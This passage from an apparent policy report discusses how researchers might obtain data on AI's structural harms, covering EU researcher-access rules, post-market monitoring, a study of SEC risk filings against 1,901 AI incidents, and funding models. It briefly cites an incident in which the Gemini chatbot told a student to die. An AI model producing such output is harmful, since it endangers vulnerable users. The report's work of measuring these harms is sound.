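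The European Union's Digital Services Act goes furthest in opening such records. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to national regulators for non-public data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would endanger security or trade secrets.

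The Act covers AI summaries in search engines that the European Commission has designated, but it covers a stand-alone chatbot only if the Commission designates that too. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature averaged about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation. Even if the Commission designated ChatGPT, researchers might get access only to records of searches, not to conversations in which ChatGPT does not search the web. To get access, researchers must also be studying "systemic risks", which include harm to elections, public health and children, but not job losses. The Act does not cover AI that employers run inside their own software.

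The EU's AI Act requires providers to monitor their products after release, but the results stay with the providers and the authorities, and outside researchers have no general right to see them. In any case, a company monitoring its recruitment software would look for errors and bias in how the software treats applicants, and would have no reason to count the jobs its customers never advertised.

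American securities law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to describe their *material* risks, those that a reasonable investor would consider important, in public filings. In November 2026, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested in *Whose Risks Count?* whether these filings cover harm to other people. They matched 1,901 AI incidents with the filings the companies involved made before and after each one, and checked whether the filings mentioned that type of risk.

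The filings covered the risk type in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2% of "social system harms", which include damage to public information, democratic processes and the distribution of power. They covered it in 2 of the 40 incidents involving the centralization of power. Coverage of system failures has improved greatly since 2019, while coverage of social harms has hardly changed. For example, Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed the type of risk behind an incident in which its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type behind an incident in which changes to its search algorithms reportedly cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%.

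Allmendinger and colleagues think the most likely reason is that nobody in particular can sue over a harm to the public, so it costs the company little. But they could not observe those costs, so some companies may have failed to report risks that did matter to investors. The true gap is probably wider, because the incidents came from public databases, which leave out most harms not tied to a specific event, and because the study excluded companies that did not file with the Commission. One of these, OpenAI, was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

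One remedy is *double materiality*, which requires companies to report their effects on other people as well as the risks to their investors. Another is for public authorities to fine companies for social harms, which would turn those harms into financial risks. Disclosure can change behavior. Injuries at American mines fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings. Mine operators can count injuries, however, while an AI company that warned investors about fewer junior jobs would have no figures to give them. Researchers would need to measure that harm separately.

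### Independent access and funding

No single source of data suits every structural harm:

| Source | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics that companies publish | Quick, and based on actual use | The company chooses what to release |
| Records that users donate | No need for the company's permission | Volunteers may be unusual |
| Access for vetted researchers | Researchers choose the question | The law limits which services and risks they can study |
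| A public register of AI exposure | Tracks many products over time | Governments would have to build it |
| Employment records linked to AI use | Includes people who never use AI | Slow, and few countries have the records |

Parikh and colleagues favor registers modeled on the networks that track side effects of medicines. Linked employment records are the best choice for missing junior jobs, since people who lost an opportunity because of a product may never have used it. For chatbots' effects on beliefs or mental health, vetted access combined with a survey would be better, because company records show what people asked but not how they fared afterward.

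Funding needs the same care. Government grants are independent of the industry, but a new government can cancel them. Companies can fund research quickly, but they can also steer it toward subjects that don't threaten them, as the tobacco industry did for four decades. The Health Effects Institute, which reanalyzed the Six Cities data, takes money from both government and industry so that it doesn't depend on one source.

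A compulsory levy could fund an equivalent for AI. At 0.05% of revenue, companies with combined annual sales of $100 billion would contribute $50 million a year. A board with no members from those companies could choose the projects, and contracts could guarantee researchers several years of funding and the right to publish without the funders' approval. Companies could check drafts for personal data and trade secrets within a fixed period, but could not delay a paper because they disliked its results.
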